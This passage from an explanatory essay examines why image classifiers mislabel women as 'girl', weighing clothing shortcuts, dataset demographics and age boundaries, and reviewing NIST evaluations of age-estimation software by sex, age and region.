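The flatfish that the network labelled "man" are a less useful comparison, because many of those pictures also contain a man. When the network labels a clothed woman "girl", she is usually the only subject in the picture, so the presence of a girl can't explain the error.

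The flatfish example shows that a misleading association can weaken from layer to layer in a network. By the last layers, "flatfish" no longer belonged to the people group, although a weaker link to "man" remained. Later layers may correct part of a clothing shortcut in the same way, so finding one in an early layer wouldn't prove that it affects the final answers.

### Who appears in pictures of swimwear

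Two audits of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures sorted by WordNet's nouns, provide indirect evidence about clothing. Both examined the widely used part with 1,000 classes. Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, used software to find faces and estimate each person's gender and apparent age. The software classified 85.9% of the faces in the class "bikini" as female.

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, also used software to rate how sexually revealing the pictures in each class were. The classes with the highest ratings mostly showed young women. Prabhu and Birhane looked more closely at five of these classes: bikinis, two classes of one-piece swimsuits, miniskirts and bras. The average estimated age in these five ranged from 24.9 years for bikinis to 30.0 for miniskirts.

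These figures show how many of the people in pictures of bikinis are women, but the hypothesis depends on how many pictures of women show bikinis, and on how much rarer bikinis are in the class "girl". Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of people in swimwear, 860 of which show women. If it has 2,000 pictures of women in all, 43% show swimwear, but if it has 20,000, only 4.3% do. ImageNet's makers found their bikini pictures by searching for "bikini", so those pictures don't show what a search for "woman" would have returned.

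CIFAR-100 also has a different origin. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) explains that it descends from Tiny Images, which its makers withdrew after Prabhu and Birhane pointed out its offensive labels. Both collections used WordNet and search engines, so they may depict women in similar ways, but the audits did not measure clothing or age in CIFAR-100.

The calculation above assumed that women in swimwear look as mature as other women. If they look younger, their ages could even count against the hypothesis, because clothed women would then look more mature than the average woman and the network should recognise them more easily. Suppose the maturity cue averages 1.0 for women in swimwear and 1.83 for the others, which keeps the overall average at 1.5. The network then labels 25.3% of clothed women as girls, instead of 32.9%, and 12.2% of clothed girls as women. The shortcut still produces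 an asymmetry, but a smaller one.

If the class "girl" includes young adult women in swimwear, swimwear could become a sign of "girl". If swimwear were equally common in both classes, r would be 1 and clothing would make no difference. If it were more common in "girl", the network would mislabel women in swimwear more often than women in other clothes, the opposite of what Fröhlich and colleagues suggest. They mention bikinis only when describing the pictures of women, so we don't know how common swimwear is in "girl" or whether ln r is positive or negative.

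The ImageNet audits can't show whether women in swimwear are younger than other women. The average estimated age was 25.6 for all the women Prabhu and Birhane found and 24.9 for the bikini class. But the two figures come from different programs, whose average ages for the 1,000 classes correlated at only 0.57, and the bikini figure includes some men. Dulhanty and Wong, who used the program that produced the 24.9, found that it was off by 5.2 years on average and by 8.8 years for people under 15, so a difference of 0.7 years is far too small to mean anything.

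### What a network can see at this size

A classifier can use clothing as a shortcut only if the clothing is visible in the thumbnail. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, studied which parts of a picture reveal whether annotators or caption writers described the person in it as male or female. They trained a network on pictures with parts hidden or removed and measured how well it could still tell the two groups apart. They used the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a random picture labelled female a higher "female" score than a random picture labelled male. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

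| What the network saw in COCO photographs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Only the person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| Only what lay outside a box around the person | 70.8% |
| Whole picture at 28 by 28 pixels, in colour | 61.9% |
| Whole picture at 28 by 28 pixels, in grey | 51.9% |
| Only the average colour of the picture | 58.0% |

At 28 by 28 pixels, close to the size of a CIFAR-100 picture, colour was almost the only information the network could use. Meister and colleagues suggest that average colour predicts gender because many of the males stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the females appear close up and have lighter skin. A network might therefore recognise a CIFAR-100 beach photograph by a large area of skin colour against blue water or yellow sand, without detecting the bikini.

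The comparison with CIFAR-100 is imperfect. People fill only 13% to 18% of a COCO picture on average, so shrinking it leaves few pixels for each person, while pictures in CIFAR-100's people classes normally have a person as the main subject. Meister and colleagues also compared males with females, not women with girls, and they stress that their correlations don't establish causes. A dataset can contain a feature that a particular network doesn't use.

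Sarridis and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect in a July 2026 study of seven models that estimate age from a face. They digitally added a single cosmetic feature to photographs of children and left the rest of each picture unchanged. Several models then gave clearly higher ages, while one model's estimates hardly changed. Each of the four features tested raised the estimated age above the models' limit of 13 for more girls than boys, although the differences were small, between 0.1 and 2.4 percentage points.

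This shows that a superficial feature can change a model's estimate of age even when the face stays the same. But the models overestimated children's ages, while the clothing hypothesis is about networks underestimating women's ages. A model that adds years for a sign of adulthood might also subtract years when a sign such as a bikini is missing. Sarridis and colleagues didn't test this, and their pictures of faces show almost no clothing.

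### Tests that could settle the question

Researchers could test the clothing hypothesis with pictures of adults only. The three main explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | Network uses clothing as a shortcut | Labels use "girl" loosely | Women in the pictures are mostly young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare women of the same apparent age in different clothes | More clothed women than women in swimwear labelled as girls | Little difference | Little difference |
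| Replace one everyday garment with another | Answers change | Little change | Little change, unless the person now looks younger |
| Retrain with balanced clothing and the same apparent ages | Fewer clothed women labelled as girls | Little change | Little change |
| Remove adults from the class "girl" and retrain | Little change | Fewer women labelled as girls | Little change |

The causes may also combine. For example, if many of the adults in the "girl" class wear everyday clothes, removing them would also change the share of images in that class that show swimwear.

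The easiest step is to count. Someone could go through the 500 training pictures labelled "woman" and note what each person is wearing, which would take a few hours. This would limit how large the effect can be, even without a count for the class "girl". The shortcut misleads the network about clothed women most when no picture in "girl" shows swimwear. Under that assumption, and with the maturity cue from the original example, these are the largest asymmetries that a network could have on clothed people if it gave clothing the right weight:

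| Share of women in swimwear | Largest directional asymmetry |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points |
| 10% | 4 points |
| 20% | 9 points |
| 40% | 20 points |

If only one woman in twenty wears swimwear, the hypothesis can explain very little unless the network relies on clothing far too much.

Next, researchers could sort the woman-to-girl errors by clothing. At the example's rates, the network would label about 20 of the 60 clothed women in the test set as girls, compared with about 1 of the 40 in swimwear. Even 100 test pictures are enough to detect such a large difference. But if only ten women wear swimwear, a network with an error rate of 22.7% would get all ten right by luck about 8% of the time. The six-network method described earlier would raise the number of test pictures of women from 100 to 600.

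A single error rate for all women could hide the effect. *StylisticBias* (2026), a study of how clothing and other visible features affect multimodal models' social judgements, found that some features shifted judgements in opposite directions for different groups, so an average over the groups would show almost no bias. Similarly, the low error rate for women in swimwear can offset the high rate for other women.

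A difference between the two groups still wouldn't prove that clothing is the cause. Swimwear shows more of an adult's build than a winter coat does, so the network may get better information about maturity. The backgrounds also differ, and the women in swimwear may be younger than those in coats. Asking observers to estimate everyone's age would help with the age difference but not with the other problems.

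Editing the pictures would deal with all of these problems. Researchers could take photographs of adult women in everyday clothes and replace a T-shirt with a blouse or cardigan, leaving the face, pose and background unchanged. If "girl" becomes more likely with one garment than with another, the network is using clothing. They could also cover the swimwear in existing photographs of adults with ordinary clothes, which would test the original claim directly without anyone having to create revealing pictures.

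These edits need two checks that the tree experiment lacked. Replacing a garment with a nearly identical one would show whether the editing itself changes the network's output. Observers should also estimate the person's age in both versions, because clothes can make someone look older or younger. If the observers' estimates change as much as the network's output, clothing may affect the network much as it affects people.

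Generated pictures could provide more examples. *GeoBiaset* (2026) tests whether models use people's appearance to guess where a photograph was taken. The clothing of its generated people comes from fixed lists of ordinary garments, but the lists differ by gender, so they wouldn't work well for comparing women with men. The women's and men's lists for white people share only a trench coat. A comparison of woman-to-girl and man-to-boy errors would need the same T-shirts, jumpers and coats for everyone.

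Editing shows whether a trained network reacts to clothing, but researchers would have to retrain the network to find out whether that reaction comes from the training pictures. They could replace the swimwear pictures in the "woman" class with pictures of clothed women of the same apparent age, keeping the class at 500 pictures. For comparison, they would train other networks after replacing the same number of pictures of women, chosen at random, with new ones that keep the original mix of clothing. They should train each version several times.

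If the hypothesis is right, the networks trained without swimwear images should label fewer clothed women as girls. In the original example, if few pictures in "girl" show swimwear, the share of clothed women labeled as girls would fall from 32.9% to about 22.7%. The share of clothed girls labeled as women would rise from 14.5% to about the same level.

Balancing the clothing might not be enough if the classifier is actually relying on beaches or swimming pools. Meister and colleagues examined a method meant to hide a person's gender by removing parts of the picture, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background. The replacement pictures should therefore include clothed women on beaches, so that the classifier doesn't come to rely on the background instead of the bikini.

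Few pictures may need to be replaced. Sarridis and colleagues kept their age models unchanged and trained a small classifier on each model's internal features, adding some of the edited photographs with the correct age group. They added only 1% as many edited photographs as there were pictures of underage people. For the most easily misled model, ordinary training with these photographs gave an accuracy of 59.2% on the most difficult kind of edit. A method that sorts the training pictures into clusters and adjusts how much each cluster counts raised this to 93.0%. Because the method doesn't require labelling which pictures contain the misleading feature, researchers could try it on CIFAR-100 without first labelling the clothes.

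Removing a clothing shortcut will probably lower accuracy on ordinary test pictures. In the original example, a network that stopped using clothing would get 22.7% of these pictures wrong instead of 18.9%, so a developer who looked only at this figure would put the shortcut back.

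## How the youth of women in online images affects the errors

A woman of 22 is easier to mistake for a girl than a woman of 50. If pictures of women show more 22-year-olds than pictures of men do, a classifier can label more women than men as children even if it is equally accurate for women and men of the same age.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. The women were younger on average in every collection.

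### How much younger the women are

For Google searches such as "doctor" or "neighbour", three paid coders sorted each face into one of seven age groups, from 0–11 to 75 and over. For celebrities, the ages came from the date of birth and the date of the photograph. Several older datasets had ages that software had estimated. These are some of the results:

| Pictures | Source of the ages | Difference |
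|---|---|---|
| Google Images, ordinary searches | Human coders | Women 0.37 of an age group younger |
| IMDb, celebrities | Birth dates | Women 6.5 years younger |
| Google Images, celebrities | Birth dates | Women 5.35 years younger |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | Birth dates | Women 3.27 years younger |
| UTKFace, faces from the web | Software, checked by a person | Women 5.12 years younger |
| CelebV-HQ, celebrity videos | Probably human annotators | 33% of women and 20% of men coded young |

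How many women are close to eighteen matters more for mistakes between women and girls than the average age does. In all three celebrity collections with birth dates, the most common age for women was in their twenties. For men, it was 40 on IMDb and 50 in Google Images.

Guilbeault and colleagues say in their main text that software estimated the ages in UTKFace, but in a figure caption they say that the ages come from public information about celebrities. The main text is right, because AICIP, which created the dataset, says that an algorithm called DEX estimated the ages and a human annotator double-checked them. The caption probably swaps the descriptions of two panels, because it also says that software estimated the ages in the Google celebrity pictures, although those ages come from birth dates.

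The UTKFace gap is therefore weaker evidence than the IMDb gap. The two also aren't fully independent, because DEX was trained to estimate ages on IMDb and Wikipedia pictures (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, *IMDB-WIKI*). If it learned to associate women with youth, it may have underestimated the ages of the women in UTKFace. In *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*, Zhang, Song and Qi (2017) describe searching for UTKFace pictures with words such as "baby", "boy", "teenager" and "15 years old", although the caption calls the dataset a random sample of the web.

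Zhu, Wu and colleagues had five trained annotators label each clip in *CelebV-HQ* and kept the majority's answer, so the dataset's figures probably reflect human judgement. But "young" may include a celebrity of 35, so the figures don't show how many of the women were near eighteen.

### What the birth dates and the census add

At least for celebrities, whose ages come from birth dates, the women in the pictures really are younger, so misperception can't be the whole cause of the gap. When ages come from observers, the gap might arise because people judge women to be younger than they are. Makeup and photo filters could also make women look younger, a concern that Delecourt raises in an article by Walsh for the University of California. Guilbeault and colleagues tested their coders on faces of known age and found no gender bias in the coders' estimates.

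Ages based on birth dates still contain mistakes. Rothe and colleagues warn that some photographs have the wrong date and that many are stills from films, which can take a long time to make. A picture on an actor's page may also show a co-star. To deal with this, in *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) removed every picture for which software predicted a different gender from the one listed, or an age more than ten years from the listed age. That left 60,000 of 150,000 pictures, and the women in them were still younger than the men.

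Guilbeault and colleagues checked whether pictures of workers show young women because working women in the United States are young. They had no census figures giving both age and gender for each occupation, so they matched 867 Google Images categories to census occupations and compared the two across five broad industries. In the Google pictures, men looked older than women in all five. In the census, women were older than men in sales, services and production in every year from 2019 to 2023, and in natural resources and construction in two of those years.

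This comparison is coarse because it sets coders' impressions against real ages and averages over very different jobs. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) points out that it is also limited to one country. But the census is needed only to judge whether online pictures distort reality. A classifier that sorts pictures of film stars will process many images of young women even if those images accurately reflect an industry that employs mostly young women.

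### How an age boundary turns youth into errors

Suppose a classifier estimates a person's age from a picture and answers "child" if the estimate is below 18. Its estimates are right on average for both sexes, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ years. The share of adults it labels as children is then:

share = Σ p(a) · Φ( (18 − a) / σ )

Here p(a) is the share of adults who are a years old, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

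In an invented set of pictures, half of the women are 22 and half are 35. A fifth of the men are 22 and the rest are 45. With σ = 4, a 22-year-old is one standard deviation above the boundary, so the classifier labels 15.9% of 22-year-olds of either sex as children. It almost never makes this mistake with the older people. It therefore labels 0.5 × 15.9% = 7.9% of the women as children, but only 0.2 × 15.9% = 3.2% of the men.

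The less accurately the classifier reads ages, the larger this gender gap becomes:

| Standard deviation of the reading error | Women labelled as children | Men labelled as children |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 4 years | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| 8 years | 16.3% | 6.2% |

The youth of women in online images may be one reason why the networks in the CIFAR-100 study labelled more women as girls than the human participants did. Both classified the same pictures, so the women's youth alone can't explain the difference, but it would lead to more errors by whichever was worse at judging age.

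The women in the example are 11.9 years younger than the men on average, a larger gap than any in the real collections. But the average gap doesn't cause the errors. If the older half of the women were 60 instead of 35, the women would be slightly older than the men on average, and the classifier would still label 7.9% of them as children. If every woman were 40 and every man 46.5, the gap would match the one on IMDb, and the classifier would label almost none of the women as children.

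Economists and statisticians call the general problem infra-marginality. When two groups are distributed differently around a threshold, applying it to both usually produces different error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates this with estimates of defendants' risk of reoffending.

Young women cause a similar problem for CIFAR-100 networks, even though these networks don't estimate an age and compare it with 18. In the previous section's example, the maturity cue averaged 0 for girls and 1.5 for women, and a network that ignored clothing labeled 22.7% of women as girls and 22.7% of girls as women. Suppose the cue averages 0 for boys and 2.5 for men, because the men in the pictures are older. The network would then mislabel only 10.6% of men and 10.6% of boys. The gender gap in child labels would be about 12 percentage points, but the directional asymmetry would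 be zero, because girls would be mistaken for women as often as women are mistaken for girls.

### What a network can learn from the same pictures

If most of the women in a network's training images are young, the network may also learn to treat being female as a sign of youth. This would be a shortcut like the bikini, and it could lower the network's age estimates for women of any age.

The shortcut makes sense when a face is hard to read. If ages and reading errors both follow bell curves, the most accurate estimate combines the age read from the face with the average age for that gender:

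estimate = w · (age read from the face) + (1 − w) · (average age for that gender), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

τ is the standard deviation of ages within each gender. Suppose τ is 12 years and the women in the training pictures are 6.5 years younger on average. For a clear photograph with σ = 4, w is 0.9, so the network's estimate for a woman is 0.65 years lower than for a man whose face looks equally old. For a blurred picture with σ = 12, w is 0.5 and the difference grows to 3.25 years. A network trained on thumbnails therefore has more reason to rely on gender than one trained on sharp portraits.

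Alvi and colleagues showed that networks can learn this link. They trained a network to estimate age from their cleaned IMDb pictures and tested it on equal numbers of women and men from each age group. It tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's. They then trained another version to remove gender information from its internal features. Its age estimates for women and men were much more similar, and its accuracy fell only from 78.9% to 78.1%.

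In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained networks on a deliberately extreme selection of IMDb pictures, in which all the women were under 30 and all the men were 40 or over. A network that learned gender from these pictures classified young men as female with high confidence. Another network, which learned age, was right about 77% of the time on a mixed test set, but only 54% of the time when all the women were 40 or over and all the men were under 30. The experiment shows that a network can rely on gender to judge age, but not how strongly networks do so when trained on ordinary collections, which are less lopsided.

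Guilbeault and colleagues also found that a language model had learned to link women with youth. In June 2024, they had ChatGPT, using the now outdated GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for people with female or male names. The names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average than men applying for the same jobs. A network trained only on labelled pictures wouldn't learn this link from text.

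### Comparing women and men of the same age

Researchers can compare women and men of the same real age to separate the effect of who is pictured from that of a learned link. In the table below, the learned link lowers the classifier's age estimates for women by two years and leaves those for men unchanged. The other numbers come from the earlier example with σ = 4, except that in the second row the women have the same ages as the men.

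| Share labelled as children | Women of 22 | Men of 22 | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the pictures are younger | 15.9% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Network has learned that women are young | 30.9% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Both | 30.9% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 3.2% |

The overall rates in the first two rows look similar, but the rates for 22-year-olds distinguish the two causes. When both causes are present, their effects multiply, and the classifier labels women as children nearly five times as often as it does men.

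The ages of the women and men being compared have to match closely. With σ = 4 and no learned link, the classifier would label 30.9% of 20-year-olds as children but 6.7% of 24-year-olds. If the women in a group aged 20 to 24 were mostly 20 and the men mostly 24, the difference in their error rates would look like a learned link. The five-year groups that Alvi and colleagues used are therefore too wide for a test near eighteen. With exact ages, a test of about 120 women and 120 men aged 22 would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the table.

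A difference between women and men of the same real age could also arise because the women in the sample look younger. Researchers could check this by asking observers to guess everyone's age. They could also train a second network on pictures in which women and men have the same ages. If the difference is smaller with this network, the original network had learned at least part of it from its training pictures.

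The image data from Guilbeault and colleagues support the claim that the women pictured online are younger than the men, but they don't show that image classifiers have learned to associate women with youth. The study didn't measure how often any classifier labelled women as girls, and it didn't include CIFAR-100 or Open Images. Open Images comes from Flickr, and the age gap in the study's only Flickr collection was just 0.18 of an age group.

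If observers estimated the ages of the women and men in the CIFAR-100 test pictures, their estimates would show how much of the error the women's youth could explain. With σ = 4, a classifier would reach a woman-to-girl rate of about 15% only if nearly all the women looked about 22. With σ = 8, it could reach that rate even if half of them looked 35.

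## How age-estimation software errs on women's faces

Some software estimates a person's age in years from an image of their face. Shops and websites use it to check whether customers meet a minimum age. Testers can check whether it underestimates young women's ages by comparing its estimates with the women's birth dates. This comparison doesn't depend on how annotators use the word "girl".

### Measuring errors in years

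If a is a person's real age, â is the estimated age and N is the number of people, the two most common measures are:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |â − a|

mean signed error = (1/N) Σ (â − a)

The mean absolute error ignores the direction of the mistakes. The signed error is positive if a program judges people too old on average, and negative if it judges them too young. Here are three invented programs that each estimate the ages of four women of 20:

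| Program | Estimates | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error | Judged under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 3 years | −3 years | 100% |
| B | 23, 23, 23, 23 | 3 years | +3 years | 0% |
| C | 17, 23, 17, 23 | 3 years | 0 years | 50% |

Programs A, B and C have the same mean absolute error, but only A generally underestimates women's ages. A higher mean absolute error for women than for men could come from either A's mistake or B's. The signed error distinguishes the two, but it doesn't measure how many women are estimated to be under 18, as program C shows.

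Testers of age-estimation software count errors at a threshold age. A false positive is a person under the legal age whose estimated age is at or above the threshold, and a false negative is a person of legal age whose estimated age is below it. If the legal age and the threshold are both 18, the false negative rate for women corresponds to the share of women classified as girls, and the false positive rate for girls corresponds to the share of girls classified as women. But most age checks use a threshold well above the legal age. At a threshold of 25, a woman of 22 counts as a false negative even if the software estimates her age correctly.

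### The NIST evaluation

The largest public test comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that evaluates face software. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, ran age-estimation algorithms on about eleven million photographs from government files:

| Photographs | Number of pictures | Number of people | Where officials took them |
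|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | US consular offices in Mexico |
| Border | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | US border crossings |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | US police bookings |
| Application | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | US immigration offices |

NIST keeps adding algorithms, and the August 2025 edition covers 33. That edition's most detailed comparisons of women and men use the application photographs, which show people from the front against a plain background. For these, NIST selected people born in 34 countries and grouped them into six regions of Africa, Asia and Europe as a rough substitute for ethnicity.

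On these photographs, 28 of the 33 algorithms had a higher mean absolute error for women aged 18 to 30 than for men the same age. The report's text says women's errors were higher for every algorithm, but that sentence seems to date from the first edition, which covered only six. The gap was often small. One of the most accurate algorithms, from Innovatrics, was off by an average of 2.5 years for women and 2.3 for men. An older algorithm from Yoti had the largest gap, with an average error of 4.7 years for women and 3.2 for men.

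Errors also vary by region. In the talk *FATE*, Hanaoka (2025) reported mean absolute errors for people aged 14 to 30 ranging from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women. These figures probably describe the best algorithm, because some other algorithms had errors of about five years for East African women.

Mean absolute error doesn't show whether an algorithm tends to overestimate or underestimate age. For East Asian women, one algorithm from the company Nominder had a mean absolute error of 2.8 years at both age 21 and age 28, but it overestimated the 21-year-olds' age by 2.0 years on average and underestimated the 28-year-olds' by 1.0.

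### Women of 18 look older to the software

Hanaoka and colleagues also give signed errors for every year of age from 14 to 52, separately for each sex and region. The following table shows three algorithms from two companies, Nominder and Ondato. The numbers are averages over the six regions, with each region counting equally:

| Real age | Nominder 000, female | Nominder 000, male | Nominder 001, female | Nominder 001, male | Ondato 000, female | Ondato 000, male |
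|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | +3.3 | +2.4 | +3.5 | +2.4 | +4.3 | +2.6 |
| 18 | +2.7 | +2.2 | +2.9 | +1.9 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| 22 | +1.7 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| 25 | +0.8 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| 30 | −0.7 | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| 40 | −2.9 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 |

All three algorithms estimated that 18-year-old women were about 21 or 22, and overestimated their ages by more than those of 18-year-old men. Ondato's newer algorithm did the same. Across these four algorithms and six regions, the software overestimated the women's ages in all 24 comparisons, and by more than the men's in 23. The exception was one Nominder algorithm's estimates for South Asians.

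The gap between the sexes reversed at age 20 for one algorithm and at 23 for the other two in the table. By 30, the estimates were lower for women than for men of the same age in every region, and in most regions they were also lower than the women's real age.

This software estimates women to be younger than men of the same age, but mostly at ages where the error is too small to put a woman under 18. At 40, the largest average underestimate in the table would make a woman about 37. In an extreme case, an algorithm from Neurotechnology underestimated the age of 42-year-old East Asian women by 9.7 years on average, which would make them about 32. Errors of this size wouldn't explain why image taggers labelled congresswomen "girl", even if the taggers had judged age as these algorithms do, because the youngest congresswoman was 34.

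For people close to 18, the spread of the age estimates matters as much as their average. The following figures assume that estimates for people of the same age follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, which is roughly in line with published errors. The newer Nominder algorithm overestimates the age of 20-year-olds by 2.3 years for women and 1.7 for men, so it would classify about 8% of the women and 11% of the men as under 18. At age 22, the older Nominder algorithm would classify slightly more women than men as under 18, about 3% compared with 2%. These shares are approximate, partly because real errors can be lopsided, as Hanaoka points out.

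The average error over thousands of women is also a poor guide to the error for any one of them. NIST ran the algorithms on nearly 2,000 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over more than two decades. The six algorithms in the first edition overestimated his age by around five years, often throughout the period. Some people look older or younger than they are, and a program can partly correct for this if it is given a photograph of the person at a known age. According to Hanaoka's talk, such a photograph reduced one algorithm's mean absolute error from 3.02 to 1.99 years.

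### Do other algorithms show the same pattern?

Nominder and Ondato supplied only four of the 33 algorithms. For the others, the share of 18-year-olds whom an algorithm judges to be 25 or older gives an indirect check. Here are four algorithms with comparatively low errors, again averaged over the six regions:

| Share of 18-year-olds judged 25 or older | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
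| Cognitec 000 | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Incode 001 | 12.5% | 3.1% |

Large overestimates were two to four times as common for women as for men. Thirty of the 33 algorithms judged a larger share of girls than boys aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older. The exceptions were two algorithms from Neurotechnology and one from Daon.

This is weaker evidence than a signed error. An algorithm whose estimates varied more for women would make more large overestimates and more large underestimates, even if its average error were the same for both sexes. The girls and boys in the 14-to-17 group may also differ in age, which matters because NIST warns that the rate rises steeply between 14 and 17. The comparison at exactly 18 avoids that problem.

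Newer results are consistent with this, but they don't include signed errors. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports on the May 2026 edition, which added an algorithm that Entrust sells under the name Onfido. The algorithm's false negative rate was 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, so it placed adult women below the threshold less than half as often as adult men. The article doesn't give the threshold or the people's ages, so it's unclear from the rates how many women near 18 the algorithm classified as minors.

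NIST's results page for a new Innovatrics algorithm plots the share of 25-year-olds whose estimated ages fall below each threshold, separately for women and men (NIST, 2026). The difference between the two curves at a threshold of 18 would be the gender gap in how often the algorithm estimates 25-year-olds to be minors. A plot for 19- or 20-year-olds would be more useful, since most programs rarely put a 25-year-old's age below 18.

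### Why the direction changes with age

The pattern resembles the bias towards an average age described in the previous section, which leads programs to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. That bias is stronger when a program can't estimate age precisely from a face.

The newer Nominder algorithm overestimates the age of 18-year-old women by an average of 2.9 years and underestimates that of 30-year-old women by 1.1 years. The signed error (estimated age minus actual age) therefore falls by about 0.33 years for each year of age in women, compared with only 0.15 in men. It reaches zero at about 26 for women and between 30 and 31 for men. This pattern would be expected if the algorithm estimated women's ages less precisely and was trained on pictures in which the women were, on average, younger than the men.

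A program that has learned to link women with youth can still overestimate the age of an 18-year-old woman. If the typical age it has learned for women is 26, this link raises its estimate for her. The link lowers estimates only for women older than that typical age, at least when nothing else affects the estimate.

This explanation is a conjecture, because NIST doesn't know which pictures the companies trained their software on. It also fits only part of the data. If the error for women kept falling at the same rate, it would reach about −4.4 years at 40, but it is actually −2.6.

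Poor picture quality adds to the overestimates. NIST's border photographs come from webcams, often with bad lighting or a turned head. On these pictures, 26 of the 33 algorithms misclassified a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older than on the application photographs. For one Incode algorithm, the share rose from 3.3% to 17.7%.

If the CIFAR-100 networks behaved like this, their blurred thumbnails would make them mistake more girls for women, not more women for girls. But the comparison is weak, because the eyes in a border photograph are on average 38 pixels apart, more than the width of an entire CIFAR-100 picture. The networks were also trained on the labels "woman" and "girl", not on ages in years.

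Whether age is expressed in words or in years probably matters more than whether the software outputs a class or a number. Hanaoka and colleagues let companies submit a separate function that answered only whether someone was above a given age. They found no evidence that such a function could do better than estimating the age and comparing it with the threshold, which is how several companies had built theirs.

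### People, software and makeup

The Nominder and Ondato algorithms overestimate the age of 18-year-old women by about three to four years. Ganel and colleagues report a similar error, four years, for people judging the age of young adults. Near 18, both software and people are therefore more likely to mistake a girl for a woman than a woman for a girl.

The participants in the CIFAR-100 study erred in the same direction as age-estimation software, but the study's networks labelled women as girls. A general inability of software to recognise young women as adults is therefore unlikely to explain the networks' errors. A more plausible cause is something specific to their training, such as the labels or the clothing in the pictures.

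Makeup may be one reason software overestimates young women's ages more than young men's. If it affects software as it affected the observers in Davis and Attard-Johnson's experiment, it makes women look older, so software mistakes them for girls less often. The NIST evaluation didn't measure the effect of cosmetics, so its results can't show how much of the difference comes from makeup.

Makeup probably isn't the whole reason. For the four Nominder and Ondato algorithms, the signed error at 18 is between 0.5 and 1.4 years higher for women than for men. At 14, when girls presumably wear less makeup, the difference is larger, at 1.6 to 1.8 years. Girls also reach puberty earlier than boys on average, so a 14-year-old girl may really look older than a boy of the same age.

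Researchers could isolate the effect of makeup by photographing the same adult women with and without it and comparing the signed errors. If makeup raises the estimates, a program that corrects for it should estimate women's ages more accurately on average, but it could also mistake more of them for girls. In the earlier example, the newer Nominder algorithm classifies only about 8% of 20-year-old women as under 18 because it overestimates their ages by an average of 2.3 years. If a correction removed that bias and left the spread of estimates unchanged, the share would rise to 25%.

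A smaller spread of errors would help more. If the errors averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 1 year, the program would classify only about 2% of 20-year-old women as under 18.

### The buffer between 18 and 25

Companies that use age estimation don't have to rely on it for people close to 18. A common rule is to accept anyone whose estimated age is at least 25 and ask everyone else for other proof of age, such as an identity document. The British "Challenge 25" policy uses the same seven-year buffer above the legal age.

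A higher threshold lets through fewer minors but sends more adults for a second check. Hanaoka and colleagues measure both effects. For minors, they calculate a weighted false positive rate:

ineffectiveness = Σ w(i) · p(i) · FPR(i) / Σ w(i) · p(i)

Here w(i) is the share of the population aged i, p(i) is the chance that someone of that age would try to use the service, and FPR(i) is the false positive rate at that age. The sum runs over the ages below the legal limit. They assume that 60% of 17-year-olds and 1.1% of 13-year-olds would try, and stress that these figures are only illustrative. The corresponding rate for adults, which they call inconvenience, weights every age from 18 to 71 equally.

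For an algorithm from Regula, one of the most accurate, the results are as follows. The last column shows the share of adults who really are younger than the threshold:

| Threshold | Minors accepted | Adults sent for a second check | Adults below the threshold by real age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

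The last two columns are nearly the same, so a perfect algorithm would send about as many adults for a second check as a real one does. Most of the inconvenience comes from the buffer, though better software would allow a smaller one. The results also depend heavily on who uses the service, since a nightclub has far more customers under 25 than these equal weights assume.

The buffer protects girls less than boys. At a threshold of 25, the Regula algorithm accepted 0.3% of boys aged 14 to 17 but 1.2% of girls. Raising the threshold to 28 lowered the rate for girls to 0.3%. With the Idemia, Cognitec and Innovatrics algorithms, girls also need a threshold about three years higher to be as well protected as boys.

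For adults, raising the threshold from 18 to 25 can change which sex gets more errors. The Nominder software estimates 18-year-old women to be older than 18-year-old men, but it estimates women in their late twenties to be younger than men of the same age. With the same bell curve as before, the newer Nominder algorithm would estimate 21% of 28-year-old women to be under 25, compared with 13% of the men. The women would have to show proof of age more often, although hardly any would get an estimate below 18. Entrust's algorithm, which has a lower false negative rate for women, seems to have the opposite effect, so a company can't assume that a buffer will affect women and men in the same way with every algorithm.

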